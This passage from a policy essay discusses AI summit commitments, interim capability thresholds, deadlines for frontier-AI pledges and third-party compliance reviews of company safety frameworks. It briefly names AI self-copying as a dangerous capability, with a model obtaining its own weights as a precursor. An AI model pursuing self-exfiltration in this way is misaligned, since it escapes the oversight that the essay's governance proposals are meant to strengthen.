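Governments have since named hosts two summits ahead and continued the scientific report, whether or not they got the idea from GovAI. But the time between summits has grown, and the Paris summit set aside no time for progress reports.

In CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan asked governments to supply the missing term by adopting interim thresholds in Paris and revising them as evidence came in. The thresholds would have combined an upper limit on computing power with a few dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help make biological agents or copy itself. Behrens and Özcan argued that imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for certainty, and pointed out that radiology and food safety also rely on expert consensus where data are scarce.

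An interim threshold can easily stay in place after the evidence behind it is out of date, so CFG wanted the summits to make regular revision a permanent task. It also wanted a working group to define terms such as "frontier AI" and "deception", and a promise from each country to create an AI regulator by the end of 2025. The Paris statement did not mention thresholds. Regulators have made more progress, but through laws in places such as the EU and New York.

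CFG thought the safety institutes and industry could develop the thresholds, perhaps with the OECD as chair. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* proposes starting instead with the Frontier Model Forum, then handing over to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. These bodies would list *precursory capabilities*, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. A model cannot copy itself to another computer, for example, unless it can get hold of its own weights, so testers could look for that skill early. The drawbacks are that industry would write the first draft and that, as the EU's experience suggests, standards bodies may finish it years late.

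### Dates, reasons and answers

Deadlines are easy to write. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted some when they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls on their models, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

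The companies had set no dates either, but did so about nine weeks later, after meeting the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will form a monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January, they will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

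The Seoul ministers had no equivalent of the task force, which could call the signatories back soon after they made the promise. But even with the new dates, the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered.

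Signatories should also have to explain any changes they make. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) reports that a July 2026 review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Having to publish their reasons might not have stopped the companies, but it would have given critics something to dispute.

Anthropic has shown that a company can disclose its own shortfalls. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had failed to follow its own policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, changed its tests for autonomy without updating the policy, left some basic techniques out of its evaluations, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin it had promised. A company's lawyers may object to such disclosures, because an admission could help someone who sues the company.

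A postponed term also needs a consequence for governments that stay silent. In Paris, the host could have listed the governments that had nothing to report on thresholds. A tougher rule would count silence as consent, so a government that disliked a proposal would have to object openly. Diplomats would resist that rule, since silence often lets them avoid a quarrel.

### Outside reviews of compliance

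A *compliance review* checks whether a company does what it promised in its framework. Judging whether those promises are good enough requires a separate adequacy review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how a compliance review could work.

The reviewer can begin by turning each promise into yes-or-no questions that it can check. If a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model, the reviewer could ask whether the company has named two people to monitor the case, reconsiders the threats every quarter and holds a meeting after each release. For evidence, the reviewer might see only organisation charts and board minutes, or it might also interview staff, read internal messages and run its own tests.

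Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer: large accounting firms, AI evaluation firms, consultants, AI auditors, security auditors and law firms. The four largest accounting firms know how to run a review and protect secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but had no experience of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm for reviews at the middle of their three levels of ambition.

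| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an evaluation firm | An accounting firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar records | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical data |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
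| If the company is not complying | It delays nothing | It delays some work until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some work until it complies in more areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

They think leading companies could manage either of the first two levels for a first review. The minimalist level would add little accountability, because a company could choose a convenient time, keep the result private and carry on regardless of what the reviewer found.

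A more ambitious review would reassure competitors as well as the public. This matters because Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' protections applies only if it has strong evidence that all of them are being careful. Reviews may also improve behaviour inside a company. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and some tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

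These reviews have serious difficulties, though. Reviewers may see details of security systems that would help a thief, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, or because a delayed release would cost them money. The company pays the reviewer, who may go easy on it to keep the contract. Reviewers also can't establish much if the framework they are checking against is vague.

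After the White House accord, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. That is a bigger obstacle to judging whether a model is safe than to checking whether a company held a meeting it had promised.

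By 2025 Anthropic and G42 had committed to compliance reviews, but neither appears to have published the result of one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to reviewing roughly once a year whether it followed its main procedures. It doesn't commit the company to publishing the findings, so Anthropic could have completed a review without the public knowing.

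METR's published assessments of Anthropic are a different kind of review because they examined the company's reasoning about risk. Anthropic lets such reviewers publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information, and it excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or if the company has heavily redacted a report on a "highly capable" model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the second condition a very high bar.

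Six companies will hire auditors, and more reviews may follow. Three American states have laid the foundation for outside audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Paragraph W3, rewritten

This invented version of paragraph W3 of the AI Seoul Summit statement keeps the ministers' aim of having threshold proposals before Paris and adds the missing features:

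1. The UK AI Safety Institute will lead a group to draft thresholds for the two kinds of capability named in this statement. Any signatory may send an expert, and the group will consult companies, academics and civil society.
2. The group will publish a draft by 31 October 2024 and final proposals by 31 December 2024. If its members disagree, it will publish the alternatives.
3. Each proposal will describe a test result so clearly that two observers with the same evidence would agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold.
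4. At the next summit, each government will announce whether it accepts each threshold, and give reasons if it does not. The host will list the governments that have not answered, and we will treat their silence as acceptance.
5. If we have not agreed on thresholds by 30 June 2025, we will ask developers in our countries to let a safety institute test any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations before they release it. This request will stand until we agree on something better.
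6. Each government will report to every later summit on how it is applying the thresholds. A government that changes its position will publish its reasons.
7. We will ask each frontier developer to commission a yearly review of whether it follows its safety framework, and to publish a summary.

Clause 2 has calendar dates because the Paris summit had already been postponed once. Clause 3 adapts British government guidance that *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* quotes. The figure in clause 5 comes from President Biden's executive order on future models, so few developers, if any, would have had to delay a product immediately.

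Suppose the group had proposed that a model crosses the threshold if beginners who use it complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons task twice as often as beginners with only a search engine. France and the other 20 Seoul signatories that later signed a Paris statement with no thresholds could have called the test unreliable or the threshold too low, but they would have had to do so in public.

### Who might have refused to sign

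No government is known to have considered a text like this, so the likely objections are inferred from what each government said and did at the time.

| Clause | Who might have objected | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: author, dates and testable proposals | France | It would host the next summit and wanted its own agenda |
| | Countries without a safety institute | Richer countries would do most of the drafting |
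| 4: public answers | Governments with slow approval procedures | A missed deadline would count as a decision |
| 5: default testing | The United States | Most of the affected developers were American |
| | The EU | Its own computing threshold was ten times lower |
| 6: progress reports | Smaller countries | They had few specialist staff and no frontier developers to report on |
| 7: compliance reviews | Developers, through their home governments | Reviews cost money and could expose failures |

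An American refusal would have mattered most. The Biden administration might have accepted clause 5, which uses that administration's own figure. But President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. His administration would probably have dropped clause 5 before it took effect, and no wording in a voluntary statement could have prevented that.

Companies would not have been signatories, but they could have lobbied their home governments. A developer that expected to pass might have welcomed clause 7 as a way to check on its rivals, while one that had no framework or had fallen behind on its promises had good reason to oppose it.

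China did not sign the original statement, so the new clauses could not have been the reason it refused, though they might have made it harder to bring China back. China might not have rejected the whole idea. Seventeen Chinese developers later made voluntary commitments that included defining "realistic safety risk baselines", according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*.

### Would these demands have emptied the room?

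Dennis and colleagues warn against demanding too much too quickly. Their warning is a strong objection to the default, the compliance reviews and the rule that silence means acceptance, because each could commit a government or company to something it dislikes.

This objection is weaker against requiring an author, a date and published reasons. In paragraph W2, just before the threshold plan, the same ministers looked forward to receiving a final scientific report before Paris from a group that already had a chair and staff, and nobody seems to have walked out over that. The six companies at the White House also accepted dates under a president who opposes federal AI legislation, although they were adding detail to promises they had already made.

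These features would cost little money but would be harder to agree on politically. A scientific report describes risks, whereas a draft threshold would require ministers to accept or reject a limit that might affect companies in their own countries. Some may have signed the original W3 because they expected never to face that choice, so adding even a modest version of these features could have led a few not to sign.

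The organisers could have kept most of them by splitting the text. Clauses 1 to 3 and the progress reports would stay in the main statement, with a public list of governments that had not answered but no rule about how to treat their silence. The default and the compliance reviews would go into an annex for willing countries. A smaller group had done something similar at Bletchley when it backed the statement on safety testing. If the United States or France had declined to sign the annex, their refusal would have been public in May 2024, nine months before the Paris summit.
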